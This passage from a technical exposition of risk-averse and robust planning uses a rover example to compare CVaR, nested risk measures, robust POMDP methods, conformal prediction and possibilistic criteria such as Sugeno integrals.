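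Exponential utility also keeps planning fairly simple, because the agent can ignore the reward it has already collected. With discounting, however, the best action depends on the time. Discounting makes later rewards smaller, and the exponential curve is nearly straight over small amounts, so the agent becomes less cautious as time passes.

### Conditional value at risk

Many engineers would rather talk about a share of cases than about $\theta$. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average reward over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. At $\alpha = 10\%$, the worst tenth of ledge crossings includes the 5% in which the rover falls and another 5% in which it arrives on time, so the CVaR is $(-200+100)/2=-50$. On the road the rover arrives late in 90% of cases, so the worst tenth are all late arrivals and the CVaR is 70.

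For any level from 5% upwards, the CVaR of the ledge is $100-15/\alpha$. The CVaR of the road stays at 70 up to a level of 90%. The two are equal at 50%, so the operator prefers the road below that level and the ledge above it. At 100% the criterion gives the plain averages, 85 for the ledge and 73 for the road. The operator hardly has to think about the level in this example, but only by luck. If the chance of a fall were 0.5%, the ranking would change at 5%, a commonly used level.

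Value at risk is an older and cruder criterion. At level $\alpha$ it is the highest reward that the agent attains or exceeds with probability at least $1-\alpha$. At 10%, value at risk is 100 for the ledge, since the rover arrives on time in 95% of cases, and 70 for the road. The rover would take the ledge even if the penalty for a fall were a million points. CVaR accounts for the size of the loss. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) note in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that banking regulation has adopted measures of this type as a standard.

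### Plans that do not survive replanning

A decision problem is time-consistent if the plan that is best at the start is still best when the agent solves the problem again after seeing some of the outcomes. Maximising the expected total reward has this property, but optimising the CVaR of the total does not.

Suppose an escort will carry the rover to the site on time with probability 90%. If the escort fails to come, the rover has to choose between the ledge and the road. The operator uses CVaR at 10%, which is the average over the worst tenth of cases. At the start, those are exactly the cases without an escort, so the CVaR is 85 for planning to use the ledge and 73 for planning to use the road. The operator plans to use the ledge. Then the escort fails to come, and the operator recalculates at the same level. The ledge now scores −50 and the road 70, so the rover takes the road instead.

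Both calculations are correct, but a robot that replans at every step, as many do, ends up carrying out a policy that it initially rated 12 points worse.

One remedy is to hold on to the original objective. It uses a formula for CVaR with a threshold $z$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\max_z\left\{z-\frac{1}{\alpha}E\big[(z-X)^+\big]\right\},$$

where $(z-X)^+$ is the shortfall of the reward below $z$, or zero if there is none. For a fixed $z$, the planner only has to minimise the expected shortfall. That is an expected utility of the total, so a state enlarged with the reward so far is enough. The planner then repeats the calculation for different thresholds and keeps the best. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott developed this method for CVaR in 2011.

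In the escort example, the best threshold at the start is 100. After the escort fails to come, the rover still compares expected shortfalls below 100, which are 15 on the ledge and 27 on the road, and keeps to the ledge. Remembering the threshold makes the rover consistent, but the operator has to accept that it will then take a 5% risk of falling that it would reject if it recalculated at the same level.

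Nested risk measures make the opposite choice. Andrzej Ruszczyński developed the approach for MDPs in 2010. The planner applies the risk measure at every step to the value of the next state:

$$V(s)=\max_{a\in A}\Big\{R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[V(s')\big]\Big\}.$$

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz prove that, under mild continuity conditions, an equation of this type has a unique solution and some stationary policy is optimal. In the example, the state without an escort is worth 70 if the rover takes the road. The worst tenth at the start is also worth 70, and the rover plans to take the road and does so.

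A drawback of nested CVaR is that its caution compounds with each step. Suppose a rover crosses ten patches of sand, with a 10% chance of losing 10 points in each. It loses 10 points on average, and about 28 on average in the worst tenth of missions, which is the CVaR of the total loss at 10%. Nested CVaR at 10% counts the loss in every patch as certain and so gives 100 points, a loss with a probability of one in ten billion. An operator can check the CVaR of the total against mission records, but the nested value has no such plain meaning.

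The choice between the two can also change the policy under exponential utility. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz discuss a 1976 example by Jaquette. At every other step an agent chooses between gamble A, which pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and gamble B, which pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. Discounting makes each choice worth a quarter of the one before. An agent that maximises the average always picks A. With exponential utility of the discounted total and $\theta=1$, the best plan is to pick B once and then always A, because the later amounts are too small for caution to matter. If the agent solved the problem again at its second choice, it would still pick B. With the nested criterion it always picks B.

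Another way to keep CVaR of the total is to record the current risk level instead of the reward so far. In the escort example, the level starts at 10% and rises to 100% if the escort fails to come, because the worst tenth of outcomes lies entirely in that branch. A rover that carries the new level values the ledge at 85 and keeps to its plan. Levels always lie between 0 and 1, whereas a running total can be any number, so this seemed a convenient way to enlarge the state. In 2015 Chow and colleagues published an algorithm that used it, and several other groups built on it.

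Hau and colleagues proved that this algorithm can miss the best policy, however finely the planner divides the risk levels. In their counterexample, an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, and the risk level is 50%, so CVaR is the average reward over the worst half of cases. In the first state the agent receives 10. In the second it can take a certain 0 or a gamble that yields 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. Taking the certain 0 gives a CVaR of 0, while gambling gives −14, because the worst half then consists of a 20% chance of −50 and a 30% chance of 10. The best CVaR is therefore 0, but the algorithm returns 4.

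The algorithm correctly evaluates a fixed policy by dividing the worst half of cases between the two states in whatever way is worst for that policy. To find the best policy, however, it considers the possible divisions first and lets the agent choose a different action for each, whereas a real agent has to commit to one policy. At the division that produces the value of 4, the gamble and the certain 0 are tied, so the algorithm may well return the gamble, whose true value is −14.

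Hau and colleagues also show that decomposing by risk level does work for value at risk, both for evaluating policies and for finding the best one. Other researchers had published a decomposition for entropic value at risk, a relative of CVaR that uses the exponential function, but it was wrong even for a fixed policy. Researchers had already applied the faulty algorithm to motion planning for automated vehicles. The method that tracks the reward so far is correct.

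### From caution about outcomes to caution about models

CVaR can also be written as an ordinary average under altered probabilities. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and reward $x_i$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\min\Big\{\sum_i q_i x_i \;:\; 0\le q_i\le \frac{p_i}{\alpha},\ \sum_i q_i=1\Big\}.$$

An imaginary opponent picks new probabilities $q_i$ to make the average as low as possible, but can't multiply any original probability by more than $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha=10\%$, the opponent can raise the chance of a fall from 5% to 50%, and the average on the ledge becomes $0.5\times(-200)+0.5\times100=-50$, as before. At $\alpha=50\%$, the opponent can only double the chance of a fall, and the ledge scores 70, the same as the road. Exponential utility has a similar form, in which the opponent may choose any reweighting but incurs a penalty for moving far from the original distribution.

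So an operator who uses CVaR because they dislike large losses makes the same decisions as one who accepts averages but suspects the probabilities are wrong by a factor of up to $1/\alpha$. We cannot tell from the rover's routes which operator is in charge.

The motives do differ in what should change the operator's mind. CVaR at 10% gives the same answer whether the estimate of 5% comes from 50 falls in 1,000 crossings or from one fall in 20, but an operator who worries about the model should treat these cases differently. With 1,000 crossings, a standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of a fall runs from 3.7% to 6.5%. Even at 6.5%, the ledge is worth 80.5, which is more than the road. With 20 crossings, the interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. At 25%, the ledge is worth only 25, so the rover should take the road until more crossings are recorded.

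Robust MDPs build this reasoning into planning over many steps. The planner has a set $\mathcal{T}(s,a)$ of candidate distributions for each state and action, and solves

$$V(s)=\max_{a\in A}\Big\{R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{T\in\mathcal{T}(s,a)}\sum_{s'\in S}T(s')V(s')\Big\}.$$

Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, established this approach in 2005. It applies the statistician Abraham Wald's worst-case rule across models but still averages within each model. At the jammed door, where waiting for ever is worth 10, a robust planner pushes if the lowest chance of opening it considers is above 1/11, or about 9%. The robust criterion also fits the usual choices in Ellsberg's paradox. A planner that considers every possible mixture in the unknown urn values a bet on either colour at zero, so it prefers the known urn for both.

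The equation assumes rectangularity, which means that the opponent can choose the distribution independently for each state and action. This allows the planner to treat states one at a time, as in an ordinary MDP, but it can be too pessimistic. Suppose the rover doesn't know how slippery the sand is, and slippery sand makes climbing harder but descending quicker. Under this assumption, the opponent can choose slippery sand for the climbs and firm sand for the descents in the same mission.

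Someone also has to choose the size of the set. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) names confidence intervals and domain knowledge as the sources. Even at a fixed confidence level, the size depends on how the interval is constructed. Simeone gives a bound that works for any finite list of outcomes. With 1,000 crossings of each route and 95% confidence, it allows the probabilities to be wrong by about 4.7 percentage points. The ledge then has a worst-case value of 71.0 and the road 71.6. The exact interval from the same records favoured the ledge, so using a valid but looser bound changes the route.

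### Hidden states and known probabilities

An agent that cannot see its state often does not know its reward so far either, because the reward depends on the state. Suppose a rover is equally likely to be at site A or site B, and has collected 100 points if it is at A and none if it is at B. It can drill for a mineral that earns 20 points only at A, or for another that earns 20 points only at B, and it wants to maximise the expected square root of its total. Drilling for the mineral at B has an expected utility of 7.24, and drilling for the one at A has 5.48. If the rover had the 100 points at B instead, drilling for the mineral at A would be better, even though its separate beliefs about its location and its points would be the same.

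Bäuerle and Rieder (2015), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, extend the belief state to a joint distribution over the hidden state and the reward accumulated so far. This turns the problem into a fully observable MDP, much as ordinary beliefs do for an ordinary POMDP. Under exponential utility, a suitably reweighted distribution over states is enough. In *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (2017), they judge the theory only slightly more complicated than for an agent that maximises expected reward. But the joint distribution is a much larger object to compute with than a distribution over states alone.

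Recent planners mostly avoid it by applying the risk measure in a different place. They work online, searching a tree of possible futures from the current belief and choosing only the next action. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) uses nested CVaR over the next belief. It adapts two common tree-search planners, POMCPOW and PFT-DPW, and tests them on two small benchmarks, the pursuit game LaserTag and the navigation task LightDark, in which the agent's sensors work better in some places than others. Each planner had four seconds per step. At a level of 10%, the adapted planners lowered nested CVaR of the cost by 17% to 51% compared with the originals. This improvement was to be expected, because only the adapted planners optimise nested CVaR.

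They also prove bounds on the estimation error for simpler relatives of these planners, which sample a fixed number of future beliefs at each step. The bounds shrink as the number of samples grows, but they contain a factor that is multiplied by roughly $1/\alpha$ with each step. Over the experiments' ten steps, this factor reaches 55 for a risk-neutral agent and about 1.2 billion at $\alpha = 0.1$. No realistic number of samples can offset a factor that large, so the evidence for these planners at such horizons is experimental.

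In a later paper, *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, Pariente and Indelman (2026) apply CVaR to the current belief instead. They replace the average cost of an action over the belief with the average over the worst fraction of the belief, then add up these costs in the ordinary way. Suppose a rover believes it has a 90% chance of being on firm ground and a 10% chance of being at the edge of a cliff. Driving forward costs nothing on firm ground and 200 at the edge, and stopping to look around costs 30. The average cost of driving is 20, so an ordinary planner drives. At a CVaR level of 10%, the cost of driving is 200, so the rover stops.

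Any standard planner can use the new costs without other changes. The bound on the planner's sampling error no longer depends on $\alpha$. The factor $1/\alpha$ appears only in a separate bound on the error from representing a belief by a finite number of sampled states. Pariente and Indelman ran 500 episodes per planner on each of four small tasks, with 200 sampled states per belief. Their LaserTag arena had danger zones that gave a reward of +10 with probability 0.9 and −90 with probability 0.1, an average of zero. The ordinary POMCPOW planner had no incentive to avoid these zones and spent about four steps per episode in them, compared with 0.04 under the new costs. The danger there comes from chance rather than from a hidden position, so the method guards against ordinary risk as well as uncertainty about the state.

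In a task where the agent had to push an object past an obstacle, this caution cut collisions by about 40%, from 2.8 to 1.7 per episode. But the agent reached the goal in only 27% to 33% of episodes, compared with 64% to 68% for the ordinary planners. The nested version of POMCPOW reached it in 71% and had 2.2 collisions, which many operators would prefer to either of those results. Pariente and Indelman attribute the low success rate to the strict level of 10% rather than to a defect of the planner. That is fair, but the criterion reacts to danger at each step separately, so an agent that is always a little unsure of its position may never find a moment that looks safe enough. Applying CVaR at each step also does not control the chance of a bad total.

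### Hidden states and uncertain probabilities

In a robust POMDP, the agent cannot see the state and is unsure which of a set of models gives the right transition or observation probabilities. Bayes' rule needs one model to update a belief, but different models can give different beliefs. In 2015, Takayuki Osogami proposed that the planner find the worst model for each action at each belief and update the belief with that model. Osogami proved that the resulting value function is convex in the belief, as it is in an ordinary POMDP, and that value iteration converges.

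The worst case depends on what the imaginary opponent knows and when it moves. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) treats a robust POMDP as a game between the agent and nature, and shows that different assumptions about nature's choices lead to different optimal policies for what looks like the same problem. For example, the agent can learn from experience how slippery the sand is if nature must fix the slipperiness once, but past slips don't help predict future ones if nature can change it at every step. Two later papers use the link to games to solve robust problems. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) does so for goals about endless behaviour, such as returning to a charger again and again, and *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) does so for goals that use rewards.

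Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, write that planning over beliefs in this way works only for small state spaces. They limit the agent's memory instead. Their policies are finite-state controllers, which have a fixed number of memory nodes, choose an action based on the current node and observation, and then move to another node. The method first trains a recurrent neural network to learn a good policy for one model in the set, and extracts a controller from that policy. It then computes the controller's worst-case performance over the whole set, finds a model on which the controller performs especially badly, and starts again with that model.

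For each controller, the planner computes a guaranteed upper bound on the average cost under any model in the set. It does not guarantee that each controller will be better than the last, or that the final one is close to the best. Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with up to about 13,000 states. In the aircraft task, the agent has to avoid a collision when the probabilities of the pilot's responses and the other plane's turns are known only to lie between 0.6 and 0.8. The typical worst-case cost was 103.3, compared with 116.0 for the best earlier method. An agent that could see the true state would incur 94.2, so the controller was within 10% of the best conceivable result. In a grid task about evading a pursuer, policies that ignored the uncertainty about the model did just as well, and in an interception task the earlier method did better with a small memory.

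*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) addresses the less demanding problem of computing how far the sensors' observation probabilities can drift before an existing policy's value falls below a given threshold. The method is proven sound and handles tens of thousands of states. An engineer can use it to check a policy from an ordinary POMDP planner without replanning.

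### Prediction sets and the worst-case rule

In all these methods the agent uses probabilities when it acts. An agent that maximises value at risk in a single decision, however, needs only the worst-case rule and a prediction set that contains the true state with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that this approach is optimal if the set is well chosen.

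Simeone gives a short proof. If an action yields a reward of at least $v$ in every state in the prediction set, the agent gets at least $v$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so the action's value at risk is at least $v$. Conversely, the action with the highest value at risk achieves at least that value in a set of states with probability at least $1-\alpha$. These states therefore form a valid prediction set, and the worst-case rule applied to that set does as well as the best action.

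At a level of 10%, the rover's prediction set can leave out the states in which the ledge collapses, since their probability is only 5%. Within the set, the ledge always gives 100 and the road may give 70, so the rover takes the ledge. At a level of 3%, the set has to include some of the collapse states, and the rover takes the road.

The result is elegant, but it depends on a weakness of value at risk. The rover that takes the ledge at 10% would take it however terrible a fall was. Simeone makes a related point, that value at risk limits how often failures happen but not how severe they are, and suggests CVaR as a criterion for safety. An agent that maximises CVaR can also follow a worst-case rule, but the rule applies to a set of distributions, as in the reweighting formula above, so a list of states is not enough.

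When the probabilities are unknown, conformal prediction can build prediction sets from past data alone, and Kiyani and colleagues' Risk-Averse Calibration algorithm designs such sets for decisions. The usual conformal guarantee holds on average over observations. If fog occurs one day in five, sets with 90% coverage might contain the true state every time in clear weather and only half the time in fog. A rover that relies on the 90% figure would be badly overconfident in fog, when caution matters most.

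A prediction set divides states into those the agent considers and those it ignores, so it has the same form as a possibility distribution that takes only the values 0 and 1.

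## Ranking actions by possibility and preference

An engineer who has only photographs of the ledge can often draw finer distinctions than a prediction set allows. They may find a safe crossing unsurprising, a damaged wheel mildly surprising and a fall very surprising, even if they could not put a percentage on any of these outcomes. Proponents of possibilistic decision theory argue that a criterion for such a person should use only these orderings.

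Fargier and Perny (2013) object in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* that averages need numbers that an ordering does not contain. Their example has two equally plausible states and four outcomes. The first option leads to the best outcome in one state and the worst in the other, while the second leads to the second-best in one and the third-best in the other. If the four outcomes have utilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the first option has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.5. If they have utilities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the second has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.4. Both lists put the outcomes in the same order, so for an operator who knows only the order, the decision depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Comparing worst outcomes favours the second option under either list.

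In von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, the operator answers questions about gambles until only one list of utilities fits the answers. This works for people who can compare gambles at stated odds, and the complaint loses its force for them. The possibilistic criteria are meant for people who can't make those comparisons.

### The pessimistic and optimistic criteria

Dubois and Prade (1995), in *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory*, proposed a counterpart to expected utility that uses only maximum, minimum and the order-reversing map $n$. Let $\pi(x)$ be the possibility of outcome $x$ if the agent takes a given option, and $\mu(x)$ the preference level of that outcome, both on the scale $L$. The pessimistic value of the option is

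$$U^-(\pi)=\min_x\ \max\big(n(\pi(x)),\ \mu(x)\big).$$

An outcome does no harm to an option if it is implausible or if it is satisfactory. Each outcome therefore scores the higher of its implausibility, $n(\pi(x))$, and its preference level, and the lowest score is the value of the option. The optimistic value is

$$U^+(\pi)=\max_x\ \min\big(\pi(x),\ \mu(x)\big).$$

The optimistic criterion scores each possible outcome of an action by the lower of its plausibility and its desirability, and the action's value is the highest of these scores. Zapico (2003), in *On Axiomatic Foundations for Qualitative Decision Theory*, traces the pessimistic formula to a 1984 paper by Whalen.

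An option's pessimistic value is at least $\alpha$ exactly when every outcome with possibility greater than $n(\alpha)$ has a preference level of at least $\alpha$. For example, a value of $\tfrac34$ guarantees a preference level of at least $\tfrac34$ unless an outcome with possibility $\tfrac14$ or less occurs. This resembles the guarantee of a prediction set, except that increasing $\alpha$ raises the required preference level and applies it to more outcomes.

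For the rover on the ledge, arriving on time scores $\max(n(1),1)=1$. Arriving late is impossible there, so it scores $\max(n(0),\tfrac12)=1$. A fall scores $\max(n(\lambda),0)=n(\lambda)$. This is the lowest of the three scores, so the ledge is worth $n(\lambda)$. On the road, arriving late scores $\max(n(1),\tfrac12)=\tfrac12$ and the other two outcomes score 1, so the road is worth $\tfrac12$ for every $\lambda$.

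| Possibility of a fall, λ | Ledge, pessimistic value | Road, pessimistic value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | Ledge |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Tie |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Road |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | Road |

The optimistic criterion always picks the ledge. Arriving on time by the ledge is entirely plausible and fully satisfactory, so the ledge has a value of 1 regardless of how possible a fall is. The road has an optimistic value of $\tfrac12$.

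The pessimistic rover's caution therefore depends on where the engineer places a rare fall on the scale. The rover takes the ledge if $n(\lambda)$ is higher than the preference level of a late arrival, and the road if it is lower. Two engineers could agree that the rover falls in 5% of crossings but send it different ways because one calls this "quite surprising" and the other "only mildly surprising".

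The ranking by expected reward also changes, at a 9% chance of a fall, but an engineer can check the 5% estimate against records. The engineer cannot use records to decide whether the possibility of a fall should be $\tfrac14$ or $\tfrac34$. With the possibilistic criterion, however, the engineer does not have to choose the size of the penalty for a fall. A fall is already at the bottom of the preference scale, so making it ten times worse would not change the ranking.

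### Wald's rule as a special case

Wald's rule ranks options by the worst outcome that could happen. Suppose the agent is totally ignorant, so that every outcome has possibility 1. Then $n(\pi(x))=0$ for every outcome, and the pessimistic value becomes

$$U^-(\pi)=\min_x \mu(x),$$

which is Wald's rule. If the agent rules some outcomes out and gives all the others level 1, the formula returns the worst of those that remain. The worst-case rule over a prediction set is thus a special case of the pessimistic criterion. At the other extreme, if the agent knows exactly what will happen, the pessimistic and optimistic values both equal the preference level of that outcome.

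A rover that follows Wald's rule takes the road as long as the engineer has not ruled out a fall, even at $\lambda=\tfrac14$. Most plans could go disastrously wrong in some far-fetched way, so Wald's rule would give nearly all of them the same terrible score. The pessimistic criterion is milder because a sufficiently implausible disaster cannot lower an option's value by much.

Degrees of possibility need not be purely ordinal. Dominitz (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, also objects to classifying every state as either possible or impossible. He instead gives each state a real number between 0 and 1 that measures how far it belongs to the set under consideration, and he extends Wald's rule, minimax regret and expected welfare to such sets. A Bayesian can still place a probability distribution on the states, because the degree of membership represents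 doubt about which states to include, not about which of them is true.

### Axioms for possibilistic lotteries

Dubois and Prade justified the pessimistic criterion in the manner of von Neumann and Morgenstern. In their theory a lottery is a possibility distribution over outcomes. An agent can mix two lotteries $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ with levels $\alpha$ and $\beta$, at least one of which must be 1. The mixture gives each outcome $x$ the possibility

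$$\max\big\{\min(\alpha,\pi_1(x)),\ \min(\beta,\pi_2(x))\big\}.$$

They listed six axioms, but Zapico found that two were redundant and that the proof relied on the unstated assumption that every preference level corresponds to some plausibility level. She uses a small example to show that, without this assumption, even an agent that follows the pessimistic formula can violate the axioms.

Zapico's corrected version has four axioms. The agent must rank all lotteries consistently, and it must be uncertainty-averse, so that knowing less never makes a lottery better. Under independence, if two lotteries are equally good, the agent can swap one for the other inside any mixture. Continuity means every lottery is as good as some standard lottery, in which the best outcome is fully possible, the worst has some level of possibility, and nothing else can happen. She proves that preferences satisfy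 all four axioms if and only if the pessimistic criterion represents them for some choice of scale and preference function.

In the rover example, continuity implies that arriving late is exactly as good as some standard lottery between arriving on time and falling. In that lottery, arriving on time has possibility 1 and a fall has possibility $\tfrac12$. By independence, we can replace the late arrival on the road with this lottery, and the mixture formula then reduces the road to a lottery with the same possibilities. The ledge is already a standard lottery, in which a fall has possibility $\lambda$. Uncertainty aversion then implies a preference for the route on which a fall is less possible.

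The level $\tfrac12$ has the same role as the probability $q$ in von Neumann and Morgenstern's version. It also lets the operator ask specifically how surprising a fall would have to be before the prospect of arriving on time was no better than arriving late.

This independence axiom is weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's because it preserves indifference but not strict preference. Suppose $\lambda=\tfrac14$, so the ledge is worth $\tfrac34$ and the road $\tfrac12$. If it is fully possible, whichever route the rover plans to take, that it will instead have to wait for an escort and arrive late, both plans are worth $\tfrac12$ and the preference for the ledge disappears. The preference can't reverse, though, because improving one part of a mixture never lowers the mixture's pessimistic value.

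The optimistic criterion has a matching set of axioms in which uncertainty attraction replaces uncertainty aversion, so raising the possibility of any outcome never makes a lottery worse. In the standard lotteries, the worst outcome is now fully possible and the possibility of the best one varies.

### Giang and Shenoy's objection and their alternative

Phan Giang and Prakash Shenoy, in *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory*, argue that the uncertainty aversion axiom wrongly equates having information with being well off. A lottery in which a fall and an on-time arrival are both fully possible is more uncertain than a certain fall, so the axiom requires the agent to like the certain fall at least as much. The pessimistic criterion gives both a value of 0. Giang and Shenoy find it unreasonable to rate certain disaster the same as possible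 success.

The other side defends a very similar case. In *The use of the discrete Sugeno integral in decision-making*, Dubois, Marichal and colleagues (2000) consider a single coin toss that wins or loses 100 euros. They argue that the player will never receive anything in between, so under ignorance the game should be worth as much as winning to an optimist and as little as losing to a pessimist.

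This argument is weak for a coin toss. It implies that the pessimist would pay 99 euros to avoid the toss if losing 99 euros ranks even one level above losing 100. An average also doesn't have to be a payoff that someone could receive, because it is used to rank options, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to one-time choices too. The argument is better when the player has no idea how the game works, but even then Giang and Shenoy's example remains awkward.

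Critics also object that the possibilistic theory requires pessimists and optimists to follow different axioms, which leaves it unclear what someone unsure of their own attitude should do. In expected utility theory, a cautious person and a bold one follow the same axioms and differ in the shape of their utility functions.

Giang and Shenoy's alternative measures utility by a pair of levels $\langle a,b\rangle$, at least one of which is 1. The pair stands for a standard lottery in which the best outcome has possibility $a$ and the worst has possibility $b$. A pair is better if $a$ is higher or $b$ is lower. On the five-level scale this gives nine pairs, which rise from certain disaster to certain success:

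$$\langle 0,1\rangle,\ \langle\tfrac14,1\rangle,\ \langle\tfrac12,1\rangle,\ \langle\tfrac34,1\rangle,\ \langle1,1\rangle,\ \langle1,\tfrac34\rangle,\ \langle1,\tfrac12\rangle,\ \langle1,\tfrac14\rangle,\ \langle1,0\rangle.$$

The agent assigns one of these pairs, $u(x)$, to each outcome $x$. The value of an option is the maximum over outcomes of $\min(\pi(x),u(x))$, calculated separately for each half of the pair. This resembles the optimistic formula, but the pairs allow it to represent caution as well.

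The ledge is worth $\langle1,\lambda\rangle$. The road's value depends on how the operator rates a late arrival. If arriving late is as good as $\langle1,\tfrac12\rangle$, the road is also worth $\langle1,\tfrac12\rangle$, and the rover makes the same choices as under the pessimistic criterion. If arriving late is only as good as $\langle\tfrac12,1\rangle$, the road is worth $\langle\tfrac12,1\rangle$, and the rover always takes the ledge, as under the optimistic criterion. The operator's attitude is now expressed by this one judgement about lateness instead of being set by the axioms.

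Giang and Shenoy prove that their four axioms contain both older systems. The pessimistic system is the case in which every outcome matches a pair whose first level is 1, and the optimistic system is the case in which every second level is 1. *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty* (2012) recovers both criteria from the pair-valued utility, writing an option's optimistic value as the pair $\langle U^+,1\rangle$. An operator whose outcomes fall in both halves of the list fits neither older system.

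A referee asked Giang and Shenoy whether the pessimistic and optimistic values together could reproduce their ranking, and they suspected not. Godo and Zapico later proved in *Lexicographic Combinations of Preference Relations in the Context of Possibilistic Decision Theory* that the two values can, if the agent ranks options by one criterion and uses the other to break ties. However, the two criteria need different preference functions. For example, if a late arrival matches $\langle1,\tfrac12\rangle$, its level is 1 for the optimistic criterion and $\tfrac12$ for the pessimistic one.

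So the pairs add less to the theory than they seem to, but they resolve the worst anomaly. A lottery that could succeed now has the value $\langle1,1\rangle$, four steps above certain disaster. Other ties remain, including the one between the rover's two routes at $\lambda=\tfrac12$, because a single outcome still determines each half of the pair.

### Sugeno integrals and Savage's axioms

All these axioms take the possibility distribution as given. *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin, 2013, first presented at a conference in 1998) instead follows Savage and derives both confidence and preference levels from a person's preferences between acts. An act $f$ leads to an outcome $f(s)$ in each state $s$, and a confidence measure $v$ gives every event a level on $L$. The measure only has to give the impossible event level 0 and the certain event level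 1, and never give an event a lower level than any event it contains. Possibility and necessity measures both meet these conditions.

The value of an act is its Sugeno integral, named after Michio Sugeno:

$$S_v(f)=\max_{\alpha\in L}\ \min\Big(\alpha,\ v\big(\{s:\mu(f(s))\ge\alpha\}\big)\Big).$$

For each level $\alpha$, the agent takes the lower of $\alpha$ and its confidence that the outcome will be at least that good. The value of the act is the highest of these results. The h-index, the largest number $h$ such that a researcher has $h$ papers with at least $h$ citations each, works in the same way. This calculation replaces the sum in expected utility with a maximum and the product with a minimum.

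The Sugeno integral is the pessimistic value if $v$ is a necessity measure and the optimistic value if $v$ is a possibility measure. For example, on the ledge with $\lambda=\tfrac14$, the necessity of arriving on time is $\tfrac34$, so the top level gives $\min(1,\tfrac34)=\tfrac34$. No lower level gives more, so the pessimistic value is $\tfrac34$, which agrees with the table.

For an act with two outcomes, the integral is the median of the two preference levels and the agent's confidence in the better outcome. If that confidence is above both preference levels, the agent values the act as if the better outcome were certain, and if it is below both, as if the worse outcome were certain. Otherwise the value is the confidence level itself, as it is for the ledge at $\lambda=\tfrac14$.

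Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin give an example of how this differs from averaging. The organisers of a lottery change the prize from a trip to the seaside to a trip to the mountains, which the player likes slightly less. A player who averages rates the new lottery below both the old one and a guaranteed trip to the mountains. A player who uses a Sugeno integral rates it equal to at least one of them. Either winning seems so doubtful that the change of prize makes no difference, or it seems likely enough that the new lottery is as good as the guaranteed trip.

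Dubois, Marichal and colleagues report a theorem that gives a strong argument for this family of criteria if only the order of the levels has meaning. It shows that a rule for combining preference and confidence levels into one value must be a Sugeno integral if it gives an outcome that is certain to occur its own level, keeps the same rankings when somebody relabels the common scale in the same order, and produces a value that varies continuously. They admit that continuity is an odd requirement here because it depends on distances between levels, and in 2000 they did not know whether a more natural condition could replace it.

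The conditions on preferences resemble Savage's, with important changes. The agent must still rank all acts and must not be indifferent between all of them. Savage's third condition requires that a better outcome in any event the agent takes seriously makes the act better. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin weaken it to require only that a better outcome never make the act worse. They drop his second condition, the sure-thing principle, under which the choice between two acts that have the same outcome in some event does not depend on what that outcome is.

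Suppose clear weather and fog are both entirely plausible. In clear weather, the ledge is safe and gets the rover to the site on time, while the road makes it late. In fog, the rover never reaches either route. If an escort takes it to the site on time in fog, a plan to use the ledge has a pessimistic value of 1 and a plan to use the road has a value of $\tfrac12$. If fog always destroys the rover, both plans have a value of 0, so the criterion no longer favors the ledge even though it is still the better route in clear weather. Under the pessimistic and optimistic criteria, changing an outcome that two plans share can create ties like this but can never reverse a strict preference. Other Sugeno integrals allow reversals.

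Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin replace the sure-thing principle with two conditions that expected utility violates. Under the first, if an act $g$ and a guaranteed outcome $y$ are each better than an act $f$, then $g$ must still be better than $f$ after the agent replaces every outcome of $g$ that is better than $y$ with $y$. Under the second, if $f$ is better than both $g$ and $y$, then $f$ must still be better than $g$ after the agent replaces every outcome of $g$ that is worse than $y$ with $y$.

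They give an example in which averaging violates the condition on caps. Let $g$ pay 1,000 with probability 0.93 and 2 otherwise, while $f$ pays 3 in the first case and 100 in the second. The averages are 930.14 and 9.79, so averaging ranks both $g$ and a certain 10 above $f$. The condition then requires $g$ capped at 10 to rank above $f$ too, but its average is only 9.44. Dubois, Marichal and colleagues regard the condition as natural for one-time choices because they think the capped act offers more in every state. In this example, however, there is a 0.07 probability that the capped act pays 2 and $f$ pays 100, and someone who prefers $f$ for that reason is not obviously making a mistake. The condition makes sense only for an agent that has already decided not to let a large gain in one state make up for a small loss in another.

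Under these conditions, the agent's preferences follow some Sugeno integral. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin obtain the pessimistic criterion by adding one more condition, which they call Pessimism. For any two acts and any event, if switching from the first act to the second only when the event happens would be an improvement, then switching only when it does not happen must not be one.

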